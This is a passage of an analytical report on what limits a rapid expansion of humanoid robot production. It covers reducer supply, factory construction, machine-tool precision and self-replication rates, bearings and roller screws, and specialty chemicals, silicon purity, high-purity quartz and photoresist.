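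The share of reducers that robot makers can obtain matters more. If they could get only a quarter of world supply, the ceiling would fall to 125,000 robots a year, leaving room for only one doubling.

These supply limits do not imply a shortage soon under ordinary demand. IDC (2026), another market research firm, forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, almost exactly what existing reducer plants could support. Most humanoids sold so far have gone to research, education and entertainment. The limits would become pressing if robots became able to do most manual work and demand jumped, the case Denain and Rivière set out to study.

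### Building the factories

A robot factory can open fairly quickly. Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic in China when money is not a constraint, based on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. Ten to twelve months is more usual there, and a new plant in most Western countries takes more than two years. In the West, converting an existing car plant is faster than building a new one. Ford refitted its Louisville plant for electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

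Denain and Rivière base their estimate of how many factories the world would need on RoboFab, the robot maker Agility's 70,000-square-foot plant in the United States. They cut its target of 10,000 humanoids a year by 40 percent to be cautious, which gives about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take around 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so even the reduced figure is at least twelve times its actual output. But car plants produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, which makes the estimate more believable.

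Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. These are small numbers for a world industry, so a shortage of human assembly workers would hardly hold back production, even without robot labour. But the estimate covers only workers for the final factories, not those who make the parts.

Assembly has also sped up faster than suppliers expect to scale. Figure, an American humanoid maker, raised its production rate from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. The company said in The Robot Report that its suppliers could scale to 100,000 robots, or 3 million actuators, over four years.

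### Adding reducer capacity

Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on existing expansion plans. That amounts to a doubling about every two years, which is slower than robot production has been growing. The time until reducers bind depends on the difference between the two rates:

years until reducers bind = doublings of headroom ÷ (robot doublings per year − reducer doublings per year)

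If robot production doubles every eight months (1.5 times a year) and reducer production doubles every two years (0.5 times a year), three doublings of headroom would last 3 ÷ (1.5 − 0.5), or three years. Robot production would by then have reached about 1.4 million a year. After that it could double only every two years, unless reducer makers expanded faster or designers found a way to use fewer reducers.

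Reducer makers have had little reason to expand quickly. In November 2025, Harmonic Drive's parent company expected only about 2.5 billion yen of humanoid orders for the year to March 2026, according to *This Japanese stock is surging on positive outlook for humanoid robot orders* (2025). McKinsey says suppliers are waiting for large orders before building dedicated production lines, but robots will stay too expensive to attract those orders until the lines exist.

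Leaderdrive now plans to sell shares in Hong Kong, partly to pay for more capacity, according to Gasgoo's *Leaderdrive Plans Hong Kong IPO*. Its gross margin on reducers and metal components was about 33 percent, which seems low for a firm whose product is scarce. Liao's *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (2026) reports that Apex Dynamics had double-digit profit growth in the first half of 2026, with reducers leading the expansion. China's market for strain wave gears was worth 3.8 billion yuan in 2025, and Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026) cites a forecast of 4.8 billion for 2026. At that growth rate of 26 percent a year, the market would double in about three years, though the number of gears is probably growing faster than their value if prices are falling.

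Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped, reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Spread over three years, this would mean doubling every seven to eleven months. They reason that reducers need accuracy in micrometres while chips need it in nanometres, that the plants need no clean rooms, and that Chinese makers invest aggressively and work close to their customers. These are good reasons to expect faster growth than in chipmaking, but the specific range of 10- to 30-fold is still a judgement.

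Leaderdrive's history partly supports both sides. SemiAnalysis reports that the company, founded in 2003, took 14 years to make its first 100,000 or so gears, which suggests that the skill is slow to learn. It also estimates that Leaderdrive had 90 percent of the Chinese market at that point. If that figure is comparable with the current estimate of 30 to 40 percent, several rivals have since learned to make the same product.

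### What could be possible by 2030

Denain and Rivière imagine the jump in demand coming at the end of 2027, when they expect production to be about 200,000 humanoids a year. Production in late 2026 is roughly on course for that. Building new plants takes up much of 2028, leaving only about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. They consider an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million by then clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

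A second estimate, based on how much faster production grew in past emergencies such as the Second World War, gives 10 to 30 million. The lower range, estimated from parts and factories, seems more reliable because it includes the time it takes to get new plants running.

Even the cautious range implies a doubling every nine to twelve months, about as fast as Binder's estimate for a whole robot economy. But the two are not equivalent, because humanoid makers can divert inputs from other users, while an economy that doubles as a whole has no outside supply to draw on.

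Denain and Rivière also assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots. Capable robots could speed up construction and run parts plants around the clock, and AI engineers might redesign parts faster. These changes would bring the dates forward, but mainly after the first waves of robots had been delivered.

### Hands

The reference robot has simple hands, and better ones could use up much of the headroom. McKinsey counts 50 actuators in the two hands of the latest Optimus, but Denain and Rivière put the number at roughly 50 per hand. Either way, the hands contain more actuators than the rest of the body.

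Denain and Rivière estimate that such hands could triple the number of reducers per robot, or more. If the number tripled for every type of reducer, the ceiling of 500,000 would fall to about 170,000, which is less than one and a half doublings above the late-2026 production rate instead of three. But fingers need much smaller reducers than hips and knees do, so existing production lines may not be able to make them. In that case the ceiling for bodies would not change, and hands would have a separate and possibly lower ceiling.

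The motors are also shrinking, and one supplier explained that at 6 to 8 millimetres across they need better magnetic materials (张, 2026, *世界机器人大会上，专家热议——人形机器人瞄准百万台产量，关键核心零部件升级迫在眉睫*, a report from the 2026 World Robot Conference).

Many jobs don't need such hands. Denain and Rivière point to warehouse work and to the robotics company Physical Intelligence, whose robots have manipulated objects precisely with simple grippers. Ciminelli argues that a purpose-built tool on the end of the arm would be enough even for wiring a data centre. An economy in which robots do all the labour would still need some dexterous hands, but it could fit them to a minority of its robots. If one robot in ten had hands that tripled its need for reducers, average demand per robot would rise by only 20 percent.

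### Designing around the shortage

Designers can also avoid the strain wave gear by changing the joints. Unitree, one of the two largest Chinese humanoid makers, uses quasi-direct-drive actuators, which pair a strong motor with a low-reduction gear. Other engineers had considered these actuators too weak for demanding work, but according to ChinaTalk's interview, Unitree improved them by making them larger and adding cooling. The low-reduction gear is usually planetary, so this choice can shift demand towards a part with an even lower ceiling, although a simple planetary gear is easier to make than the precision type in Denain and Rivière's count.

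New ways of making reducers could help more. The head of Schaeffler's Chinese business told the same conference that most firms machine one type of robot reducer from metal, which is slow, and that Schaeffler, a German parts maker, has switched to stamping it. Harmonic Drive's parent company agreed with NPR-Riken in September 2026 to develop a resin strain wave gear, according to a list of company announcements on Daiwa Investor Relations. Resin gears would probably best suit lightly loaded joints, such as those in the fingers.

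### Behind the parts list

Up to the ceiling, it is enough to count finished parts, because the supply chain behind them already exists. Factories that make 3 million planetary reducers a year must already have the steel, grinding wheels and machines to do so, and robot makers only have to outbid other customers. Past the ceiling, the supply chain has to grow too. Supplying 10 million humanoids takes 20 times as many planetary reducers, and with unchanged methods that means about 20 times as many machines to cut and finish them, plus the additional steel and consumables.

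The same applies to the other parts. Makers of ball screws usually finish them by grinding, which is slow and expensive, according to Global Times' *Chinese scientists achieve major breakthrough in precision machining research* (2026). Many American firms wind their own motors but buy the magnets and aluminium, and even the chemicals for processing the magnet metals come largely from China, according to Ciminelli. Switching to stamped reducers would shift some demand from cutting machines to presses and hardened dies. Denain and Rivière's 10- to 30-fold expansion therefore depends on whether the makers of this equipment can deliver it within about two years, while every other parts supplier is also ordering more.

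## Machine tools, bearings and the making of accuracy

A reducer maker that wants to expand has to buy machine tools, the powered machines that cut, grind or press metal into shape. 徳田 (2026) explains in *＜5分でわかる工作機械トレンド＞9月は過去最高の受注額､｢年間2兆円達成｣に王手も浮上する｢AI過剰投資｣の懸念* that the Japanese also call them "mother machines" because so many other machines contain parts that machine tools made. Machine tools have become more accurate over the past two centuries, even though older ones make the parts of new ones, because engineers found ways to make a part more accurate than the tool that shaped it. Without those methods, errors could accumulate with each generation.

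### Three plates and a flat surface

Precision starts with a flat surface, which builders need as a reference to make a straight slide or a square corner. In the 1830s the English engineer Joseph Whitworth made flat metal plates by hand. According to his account, reprinted in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, he coated one plate thinly with colouring and rubbed another over it to show where they touched. He scraped down those high spots by hand and repeated the test until the plates matched.

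Two matching plates need not be flat, since a dome fits a bowl, so Whitworth fitted a third plate to both of the others. Let a, b and c be the heights of the three plates above a perfect plane at the points where they meet, with hollows counted as negative. Two plates touch everywhere only if each bump meets an equal hollow:

a = −b, b = −c, a = −c

The first two equations give a = c. The third gives a = −c, so a equals its own negative and must be zero. Then b and c are zero as well, and all three plates are flat.

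The same logic works if the worker laps the plates against each other with abrasive paste instead of scraping them. *The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) illustrates one sequence. A worker first rubs a red and a green plate together until they match, then rubs a blue plate on the red one. Green and blue now have the same error, for example a dome, because both match red. Two domes don't fit each other, so rubbing green and blue together wears both down. A few more pairings reduce the error in red as well, and the worker repeats the cycle until the plates are flat enough.

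The algebra has a gap, however, because turning one plate over to face another swaps its left and right sides, so some shapes can match their own copies. The simplest is a twist, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. Ash demonstrates this in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* with three sheets of paper marked H and L at the corners. When one sheet closes over another like a book, every H lands on an L, so three identically twisted plates pass all three tests. Turning one plate by 90 degrees reveals the error, because high corners then meet high corners.

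A more complicated twist can survive the quarter turn, although Ash looked for one and thought he had proved that none exists. A plate with four high and four low sectors around its centre looks the same after a quarter turn, and each high sector still meets a low one. An eighth of a turn exposes the error. Ai and Wyant's *Absolute testing of flats decomposed to even and odd functions* compares three optical flats in eight positions, with turns of 180, 90 and 45 degrees, and describes the twist-like part of the error as the difficult one to obtain. Finer patterns would need smaller turns, but sliding the plates over each other during lapping also tends to wear these patterns away.

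The method needs no accurate tool to begin with. Parks, Shao and Evans (1998), in *Pixel Based Absolute Topography Test for Three Flats*, used light instead of colouring to apply it to surfaces 150 mm across that were flat to better than 0.025 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). Evans, Hocken and Estler, in *Self-Calibration*, survey many other ways to measure a part accurately without a calibrated reference. A robot economy would therefore not depend on a few master standards in national laboratories, although using them would save time.

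According to *The testing of plane surfaces*, a 1912 Royal Society paper, the only way to make a true plane without a reference plate is to make three plates, but any one of them can then serve as the reference for more. Workshops today buy granite plates. A top-grade round plate 600 mm across has to be flat within 1.6 µm, and the lowest of the three grades allows 6.3 µm, according to *Machinery's Handbook, 31st Edition*. Plates wear with use, so they need periodic relapping.

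### Screws, standards and averaging

To make parts to size, machine tools also have to move by known distances, and for most of their history they did so with a screw. If a screw has ten threads per centimetre, one turn moves the slide by a millimetre, and a hundredth of a turn moves it by 10 µm. Any error in the screw directly causes an error in the part.

Henry Maudslay, the London engineer who trained Whitworth, reduced such errors by averaging. One of his screws had 50 threads per inch and a nut a foot long, so the nut engaged 600 threads at once. If each thread is a little out of place at random, the errors partly cancel, and the error of the nut falls with the square root of the number of threads:

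error of the nut ≈ error of one thread ÷ √600, or about 1/24

Averaging doesn't help if every thread is slightly too long, because the errors then add up along the screw. To correct this, builders of precision lathes measured the screw and fitted a bar beside it, shaped to match the errors. As the slide moved, a lever followed the bar and turned the nut slightly forwards or backwards to cancel the error. The corrected lathe could cut a more accurate screw than its own.

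Whitworth used the screw as a measuring instrument. His machine had a screw with 20 threads per inch, driven by a wheel with 200 teeth. Each full turn of a hand wheel with 250 divisions advanced the toothed wheel by one tooth, so one division moved the measuring face by a millionth of an inch, about 0.025 µm. Grace's Guide calls this a theoretical resolution. IMechE's *Objects of Engineering* explains that the machine could detect very fine differences between a part and a standard bar. Its measurement of the part's absolute size, however, was only as reliable as the bar.

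The improvement was still large. Maudslay's surfaces were true to about a thousandth of an inch (25 µm), and Whitworth's were a hundred times flatter, according to the Linda Hall Library. In 1841 Whitworth also proposed a national system of screw threads, which allowed a bolt from one firm to fit a nut from another. Others had invented most of what made him famous. An 1887 obituary in Grace's Guide credits him with getting industry to adopt the true plane and the measuring machine, which others had suggested before him.

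### Correcting errors in software

A computer can do the job of the shaped bar and correct many kinds of error at once. A slide that should travel in a straight line can go wrong in six ways: it can move too far or not far enough, drift sideways, drift up or down, or tilt about any of three axes. A machine with three slides has 18 such errors, plus three more if the slides are not exactly at right angles.

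Some of these errors are random, but others recur on every pass and can be measured once and subtracted. If a slide stops 10 µm too far every time, give or take 1 µm, the controller can aim 10 µm short and cut the error to about 1 µm. In the 1970s the US standards bureau, now NIST, tested this on a Moore Special Tool measuring machine that repeated its horizontal movements to about 0.025 µm. Engineers mapped the machine's errors at points 5 cm apart throughout its working volume, according to NIST's *Three Dimensional Metrology*. They also fitted lasers to measure position, so the machine's screw, one of the most accurate in the world, was used only to move the table.

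Industry took up error mapping within a few years, and nearly all measuring machines now use it. It makes accuracy cheaper because slides must still be repeatable but no longer have to be almost perfectly straight. Mapping also replaces some of the slow work of skilled scrapers with lasers, scales and controllers, which factories can produce in volume. It can't correct random errors, so the machine still needs stiff castings, good bearings and a steady temperature. Steel expands by about 11.5 µm per metre for each degree Celsius, which is more than the tolerance of many precision parts.

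### Grinding and sorting a precision bearing

Bearing makers use these methods in mass production. In one common type of grinder for ball tracks, the hardened ring rotates against two fixed supports, or shoes, that touch its outer surface. The roundness of the track then depends mostly on that surface and much less on wobble in the spindle that turns the ring. A fine oscillating stone then smooths the track to a roughness of a few hundredths of a micrometre.

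Bearings come in standard accuracy classes. In the normal class, the inner ring of a bearing with a 25 mm bore may wobble by up to 13 µm as it turns. The limit is 4 µm in a class often used for machine spindles and 2.5 µm in the finest class.

Bearing balls are made even more accurately. Thousands of them roll between two heavy grooved plates with abrasive paste, constantly changing direction. The largest balls and the high spots on each ball carry the most load and lose metal fastest, so the batch becomes rounder and more uniform than the plates that shape it. A grade 5 ball, common in precision bearings, must be round to within 0.13 µm.

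Sorting parts by size then gives a closer fit than grinding alone. Suppose the tracks of the inner and outer rings each vary by 10 µm in diameter. If workers paired rings at random, the gap left for the balls could vary by 20 µm. If the maker instead uses a gauge to sort the rings into groups 1 µm wide and picks balls to suit each pair, the variation falls to about 2 µm. Only the gauge has to be accurate to a micrometre, so a factory short of the best grinders can partly compensate with measurement and a larger stock of parts.

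Besides grinders and boron nitride wheels, a bearing plant needs ball-lapping machines, gauges, diamond rolls to restore the wheels' shape, fine stones, abrasive paste and filtered coolant. JTEKT makes both grinders and bearings, so in a shortage it could keep its grinders for its own plants.

### Making a planetary roller screw

A planetary roller screw is harder to make, which fits McKinsey's view that it is the riskiest part of a humanoid's joints. The maker starts with a bar of bearing steel or a similar alloy, turns it to size and cuts a rough thread. The maker then hardens the steel, which bends the bar and changes its size slightly, so the bar has to be straightened and ground on the outside. A thread grinder finishes the thread with a thin wheel shaped to match the groove. The wheel travels along the screw in exact step with the screw's rotation, so an error in the grinder's movement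 becomes an error in the screw.

International accuracy classes limit how far a screw's travel may deviate from its nominal value. Over 300 mm, the usual limit is 6 µm in a high-precision class and 23 µm in a more ordinary one. Warming a 300 mm screw by one degree Celsius lengthens it by about 3.5 µm, more than half of the tighter limit, so screw makers control the temperature of their grinding rooms and coolant.

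The nut is usually the slowest part to grind. The wheel has to fit inside it on a thin shaft that bends under load, so the grinder can remove only a little metal at a time. The rollers need threads that match both the screw and the nut, and small gear teeth at each end to keep them in step. Makers sort the rollers by diameter, because a roller that is a few micrometres too large carries more than its share of the load and wears out early.

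Thread grinders come from a few specialists, including Drake in the United States, Mitsui Seiki in Japan and a subsidiary of Qinchuan in China. Some parts can be threaded without grinding. Rolling presses the thread into soft steel in seconds, though hardening then distorts it. Hard whirling uses a ring of fast-moving cutters to cut the finished thread into hardened steel. A robot can also use a less accurate screw than a machine tool can, if a sensor measures the joint's true position and the controller corrects the error, but this doesn't help when the screw's rollers share the load unevenly.

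### Who makes the machines

The world produced €76.1 billion of machine tools in 2025, according to the German machine-tool builders' association VDW's *Marktbericht 2025* (2026). Five countries made 74 percent of them by value: China 36 percent, Germany about 12 percent, Japan 10 percent, and the United States and Italy 8 percent each. No single country could stop world production, but these figures combine everything from simple presses to the most accurate grinders, so they don't show how concentrated production of the most accurate machines is.

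The market for the most accurate machines is smaller and more concentrated. Moore Nanotechnology Systems and Precitech in the United States make lathes that cut optical surfaces with diamond tools. Kern in Germany and Yasda and Mitsui Seiki in Japan make very accurate milling machines, and Studer in Switzerland is known for its cylindrical grinders. Few factories need this level of accuracy, and robot gears don't require it, but machine builders use some of these machines to make parts for other machines.

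Many competing builders also buy components from the same suppliers. Fanuc and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan and Siemens and Heidenhain in Germany are leading makers of controllers. Heidenhain, Renishaw in Britain and Magnescale in Japan make scales, the finely marked strips used to measure a slide's position. THK, NSK, Hiwin and Bosch Rexroth make guides and ball screws, while SKF, Schaeffler, NSK, NTN and JTEKT make spindle bearings. A shortage at one of these firms would affect builders in several countries at once.

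Delivery times have grown with the AI boom. Japanese machine-tool orders reached 223.2 billion yen in September 2026, according to 徳田, up 60 percent from a year earlier and the highest since records began in 1988. Demand from data centres, chipmaking equipment, aircraft, ships and energy drove the increase, and parts shortages are lengthening deliveries. October orders were up 42.5 percent on the year, according to dpa-AFX's *Japan Machine Tool Orders Rise 42.5%* (2026). By July, buyers of ball screws were waiting more than five months, according to Goldman Sachs, cited in TechNews's *滾珠螺桿交期飆破五個月！外資揭秘 AI 點燃台灣自動化漲聲大爆發* (2026). Makers of chip equipment face waits of up to 40 months for some critical parts, according to Wang's *Chip equipment makers face waits of up to 40 months for critical parts* (2026), but most of those parts are more exotic than anything in an ordinary lathe.

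VDW reports overcapacity, falling prices and short delivery times in China's machine-tool market. Buyers who can use an ordinary Chinese machine may therefore get one quickly even while the best Japanese machines are scarce.

### How far China has caught up

China overtook Germany as the largest exporter of machine tools in 2025, with €8.6 billion of exports against €7.1 billion. VDW attributes this partly to machines that are "good enough", and adds that Japanese, German and Swiss firms make some of China's exports in their Chinese plants. Chinese buyers still imported about a fifth of their machine tools by value that year. They bought €23.4 billion worth, while Chinese production minus exports came to €18.7 billion.

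The columnist 星海情报局 (2026), in *日本断供，中国机床的危与机*, argues that China's best machines no longer have any serious technical weakness. The column is openly partisan and a poor basis for judging accuracy. The columnist also says that Japan tightened its export rules in August 2026 for five-axis machines with a positioning accuracy of 3 µm or better, and for scales, precision rotary tables, motor spindles and maintenance. If so, Japan apparently still expects China to struggle to replace them. The trade figures are consistent with China being able to supply most of the machines a robot economy would need but still depending on imports for some of the most accurate machines and components.

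### Originating accuracy and copying it

About 170 years separate Maudslay's early work from the first computer error maps, but most of that time went into finding methods that engineers can now look up. The history is therefore weak evidence that precision must take generations to build up. Wayne Moore's *Foundations of Mechanical Accuracy* (1970) explains how to control precision to millionths of an inch in 353 pages, with more than 550 photographs and drawings. NIST calls it an excellent description of how to make a measuring machine like the one NIST used.

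Machine-tool builders have to learn things that aren't in books, such as how long to age a casting or how hard to tighten a bearing, and they may keep the answers secret. China's long effort to catch up is a better guide to how long an excluded country would need than to how fast the existing makers could expand. Chinese firms were trying to copy competitors who withheld their designs, and export controls limited what they could buy. According to 星海情报局, one Chinese firm bought the German builder Schiess in 2005, but German rules stopped it from transferring the technology. If Fanuc or Studer opened another plant, it would already have the drawings, test procedures and experienced engineers.

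### How fast machine tools can copy themselves

An expanding machine-tool industry needs machine tools of its own. Its maximum growth rate depends on how much of its output it normally buys to keep going. Call this share s, and include purchases by suppliers that machine parts for the industry. If these purchases only replace worn-out machines, and a share d of the stock wears out each year, the industry's own stock equals s/d years of its output. If it then kept all its output for itself, its stock would grow at this yearly rate:

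growth rate = d/s − d

VDW's figures give a rough upper limit for s. Mechanical engineering, which includes makers of pumps, engines and gears as well as machine tools, bought 27 percent of German machine-tool output in 2025. The machine-tool industry and its suppliers probably bought much less, even counting foundries and electrical firms outside that category. The table assumes that 10 percent of machines wear out each year, the low end of the usual range. The last column adds a six-month delay between cutting a machine's parts and putting the machine to work.

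| Share of output the industry needs for itself | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 27 percent | 2.6 years | 3 years |
| 10 percent | 9 months | 13 months |
| 5 percent | 4 months | 8 months |

Machining hours provide a rough check. Suppose a machine sells for €200,000 and an hour of machining costs €50. Even if the whole price went to machining, it would pay for only 4,000 hours, about a year's work for one machine tool on two shifts. Each machine could then make the parts for at least one more every year, which corresponds to the table's 10 percent row. But castings, electronics and assembly take up much of the price. If machining took 1,000 hours, each machine could make the parts for four others a year, and the stock could double in about five months even with the delay. The prices are only illustrative, and large or unusually accurate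 machines need more hours, but the calculation suggests that the 27 percent row is too pessimistic.

Robots could also run the machines more hours a week. Two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, use 80 of 168 hours. If machines worked twice as many hours and wore out twice as fast, the doubling time in the 27 percent row would fall from 3 years to about 1.7.

These doubling times assume that the machine-tool industry keeps every machine it makes, but in an economy that doubles every year it would also have to supply the makers of robots, bearings and everything else. If the industry normally needs 5 percent of its own output, it would have to keep about 56 percent to double its stock of machines each year with the six-month delay. If it normally needs 9 percent, it would have to keep everything. Running the machines for twice as long would raise that limit from 9 percent to about 16 percent.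 A yearly doubling therefore seems possible for ordinary machine tools, but without much margin.

The industry has never grown nearly that fast for long in peacetime. World output rose by 81 percent between 2009 and 2012, a doubling time of about three and a half years, but the rise began in a slump that had left factories idle. From 2006 to 2025, output rose by only 57 percent in current euros. Weak demand explains much of this slow growth, so the record is a poor guide to how fast the industry could grow if customers wanted every machine it could make.

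The calculation also wrongly treats machine tools as interchangeable. A lathe can make parts for a thread grinder but can't grind a precision screw, so a shortage of thread grinders could hold back the rest of the industry even if there were thousands of spare lathes. The parts shortages of 2026 suggest that the supply of components such as ball screws currently limits deliveries more than the time it takes to cut metal.

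## Specialty chemicals, catalysts and high-purity materials

A machine shop can make replacements for most broken parts, but not the rust inhibitor in its coolant or the light-sensitive resin used to make chips. Industry uses thousands of such substances in small amounts, because a little of one material can change how a lot of another behaves. A few layers of molecules can cover a surface, a catalyst can speed up the same reaction millions of times, and one boron atom per ten million silicon atoms can change how well a wafer conducts.

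Quartz refining can depend on specialty chemicals that it uses only in small quantities. In *Analyzing petrographic characteristics and trace element distribution of high-purity quartz deposits*, Khan, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed feldspar from quartz sand by flotation, in which air bubbles lift one mineral to the surface of a tank and leave the other behind. The bubbles stick to the feldspar only after soap-like chemicals have coated it. Khan and colleagues used two of these chemicals, at about half a kilogram of each per tonne of sand. A refinery that relies on this method can't work without them, but a 20-tonne truckload of each would treat 40,000 tonnes of sand. Such chemicals are therefore cheap to stockpile, provided they don't degrade in storage.

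### Why there are so few producers

Large chemical plants cost less per tonne of capacity than small ones. Engineers often estimate the difference with a rule of thumb:

cost of plant ∝ capacity^0.6

By this rule, a plant with a tenth of the capacity costs a quarter as much, so each tonne of capacity costs 2.5 times as much. If the world needs 2,000 tonnes of an additive a year and an economical plant makes 1,000 tonnes, two plants can meet the demand, and a third would leave all three partly idle.

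Growth removes this obstacle. After three doublings, demand in the same market would be 16,000 tonnes, enough for 16 plants. Buyers could also afford to buy from smaller, less efficient plants before then. If an additive accounts for 0.1 percent of a robot's cost, paying 2.5 times as much for it makes the robot 0.15 percent more expensive.

Trade secrets and qualification are harder to overcome with money. Firms seldom publish how long qualification takes, but one lithium refinery gives a rough idea. AMG opened its plant in Bitterfeld, Germany, in September 2024. By February 2026 the plant was making battery-grade lithium hydroxide to specification, but customers had not finished qualifying the product, according to SMM's *AMG Lithium's Q4 2025* (2026). Part of those 17 months went into getting the plant to run properly.

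Buyers commonly take six months to two years to qualify a new chip material, and much of that time goes to making and testing trial chips. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced chip factory. A standard reliability test then runs the finished chips hot for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Two rounds of trial wafers and one reliability test therefore take more than seven months. AI engineers could test many candidates in parallel and need fewer rounds, but they could not shorten the remaining rounds much unless the buyer accepted more risk.

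### What "nine nines" means

Silicon for chips must be at least 99.9999999 percent pure, known in the industry as nine nines. At that purity, one atom in a billion is an impurity, or about 50 trillion per cubic centimetre. The raw material is plentiful. Silicon metal is about 99 percent pure when it leaves the furnace, and Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, lists its main uses as aluminium alloys and silicones. Refining it to nine nines requires cutting the impurities by a factor of ten million.

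The usual method is to react the silicon with hydrogen chloride, which turns it into a liquid that boils at about 32 °C. The refiner distils this liquid repeatedly and then breaks down its vapour on hot rods, where pure silicon builds up. Repeating one step is not enough, because distillation removes iron easily but struggles with boron compounds that boil at similar temperatures. The equipment also adds impurities of its own:

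impurity after a step = r × impurity before it + a

In this formula, r is the fraction of the impurity that remains after each step, and a is the amount that the vessel, air and reagents add. Repeating the step can never bring the impurity below a/(1 − r). If each step removes 90 percent but adds 10 parts per billion, the limit is about 11 parts per billion. Getting below that takes cleaner pipes, acids and air, not more of the same equipment. Even the final cleaning of the silicon has its own production line. The German producer Wacker opened a new one for chip-grade material in May 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

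Impurities also get harder to measure as materials get purer. Khan and colleagues dissolved 50-milligram quartz samples in acid to analyse them. A sample with 10 parts per billion of iron would contain half a nanogram of it. Five grams of acid with only 0.1 parts per billion of iron would add just as much, so the acid has to be far purer than the quartz. According to *Advanced Processing Techniques and Impurity Management for High-Purity Quartz*, a common electron-beam method often can't detect such low concentrations, and in mass spectrometry one element's signal can be mistaken for another's.

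High-purity chemicals can be made using only less pure ones. A laboratory can purify ordinary acid by evaporating it slowly in a clean plastic still, then use the purified acid to clean the next still. A robot economy could rebuild the whole supply chain for high-purity materials this way if it had to, although expanding existing plants would be faster.

### Quartz for silicon crucibles

To make wafers by the Czochralski process, manufacturers melt the purified silicon in a fused-quartz crucible, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a single large crystal. According to *Structural evolution of water and hydroxyl groups* (Gaweł, Ulvensøen and colleagues, 2020), a crucible for solar silicon typically spends several hundred hours above 1,500 °C, and the quartz sand for it should contain less than 20 parts per million of metals. The sand also has to be dry, because traces of water soften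 the crucible and make bubbles grow in its walls.

Khan and colleagues tried to reach this purity with ordinary vein quartz from Pakistan. They heated the rock to 900 °C, quenched it in water, ground and sieved it, and used magnets to remove iron left by the crusher. After ultrasonic cleaning and flotation, they heated the sand again, to 1,050 °C, quenched it and leached it with acid. Impurities fell from about 100 ppm to between 12 and 35 ppm in three samples. The worst sample had 30.15 ppm of aluminium, just over the usual limit of 30. Aluminium is hard to remove because some of its atoms replace silicon inside the crystal, where acid can't easily reach them, so a deposit with unusually pure crystals has a lasting advantage.

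The best-known deposits of high-purity quartz are around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where Sibelco and The Quartz Corp operate. BloombergNEF estimated in 2023 that the two operations supplied more than 80 percent of the world's commercial high-purity quartz, according to Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*.

Hurricane Helene shut both mines down on 26 September 2024. They suffered only minor damage and were back at full capacity and shipping in October, according to the US Geological Survey's *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2025). The Quartz Corp (2024) had stocks of finished product and of raw material in Norway, where it purifies its quartz, and expected no critical shortage. The storm therefore showed that stocks could cover a few weeks without the mines, but it did not test how chipmakers would cope if the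 deposits were lost.

New capacity takes about two years to build. In April 2023 Sibelco announced a $200 million project to double its capacity by 2025. It later reported plans for a larger expansion from 2024 to 2027, costing about $500 million. If "larger" refers to capacity, the two projects would more than triple the total in about four years, doubling it every two and a half years or less. Demand has since weakened, and Sibelco (2026) still described the solar market for its quartz as challenging in the first half of 2026.

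The size of the deposits would eventually limit a faster expansion. Sibelco says its deposits could last more than 100 years, but a supply that lasts 100 years at constant output lasts only about six if output doubles every year. Other deposits would then be needed. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, reports that China announced more than 35 million tonnes of reserves in 2025. In initial tests, this quartz reached 99.995 to 99.998 percent purity, or 20 to 50 ppm of impurities, compared with less than 10 ppm for Spruce Pine quartz.

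Manufacturers can also grow quartz. Goodin puts the price of cultured crystal at about $200 a kilogram, compared with at most $12 for natural high-purity quartz. If growing the silicon for one wafer uses 50 grams of quartz, the switch would add about $10 to the cost of a wafer that may carry thousands of dollars' worth of chips. Solar manufacturers could not afford the switch, since their silicon sells for less than $10 a kilogram. Cultured quartz production would also have to grow enormously. The US imported about 70 tonnes of cultured crystal for electronics in 2025, while US companies sold or used roughly 100,000 tonnes of high-purity quartz.

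Chipmakers already pay for synthetic quartz where they need it most. *Fumed Silica-Based Ultra-High-Purity Synthetic Quartz Powder via Sol–Gel Process* reports that some crucibles have an inner layer made from synthetic quartz powder, which can contain less than 0.1 ppm of metals, compared with up to 10 ppm in natural quartz.

### Photoresist

Photoresist is a light-sensitive coating that a chip factory spins onto a wafer and later strips off, as Sean (2026) explains in *Photoresist vs Photomask*. In the most common type for advanced chips, light releases a small amount of acid in the exposed areas. When the factory bakes the wafer, each acid molecule breaks bonds in many molecules of the surrounding plastic, and a developer solution then washes those areas away. The remaining photoresist protects the wafer under it during etching.

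Most of the liquid photoresist flies off the wafer during spinning. What remains is tiny: a film 50 nanometres thick on a 300-millimetre wafer has a volume of about 3.5 cubic millimetres, less than a tenth of a water drop. Even with so much wasted, the world's chip factories need only a small chemical industry to supply them, and they order dozens of formulations for different layers.

Photoresist makers synthesise the plastic and the acid-releasing compound, purify both, mix them with solvent and pass the liquid through very fine filters. Each batch must perform like the last, because a slight change in sensitivity changes the width of the lines on the chip. To check this, makers need access to the same kind of exposure machines that their customers use, which are among the most expensive machines in any factory.

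Japanese firms lead the photoresist market. *世界シェア25％！ 東京応化工業が半導体｢EUVフォトレジスト｣で独走する理由* (田宮, 2025) gives Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK) a world share of 25 percent in its headline. TOK and its rival JSR are the two leaders in resists for extreme ultraviolet light, which prints the finest patterns, according to FACTA's *シェアトップ／快進撃続く「東京応化工業」揺さぶるJSRの「MOR」* (2026). JSR also offers a resist based on metal oxide instead of plastic, so a competitor doesn't necessarily have to copy the leader's formula.

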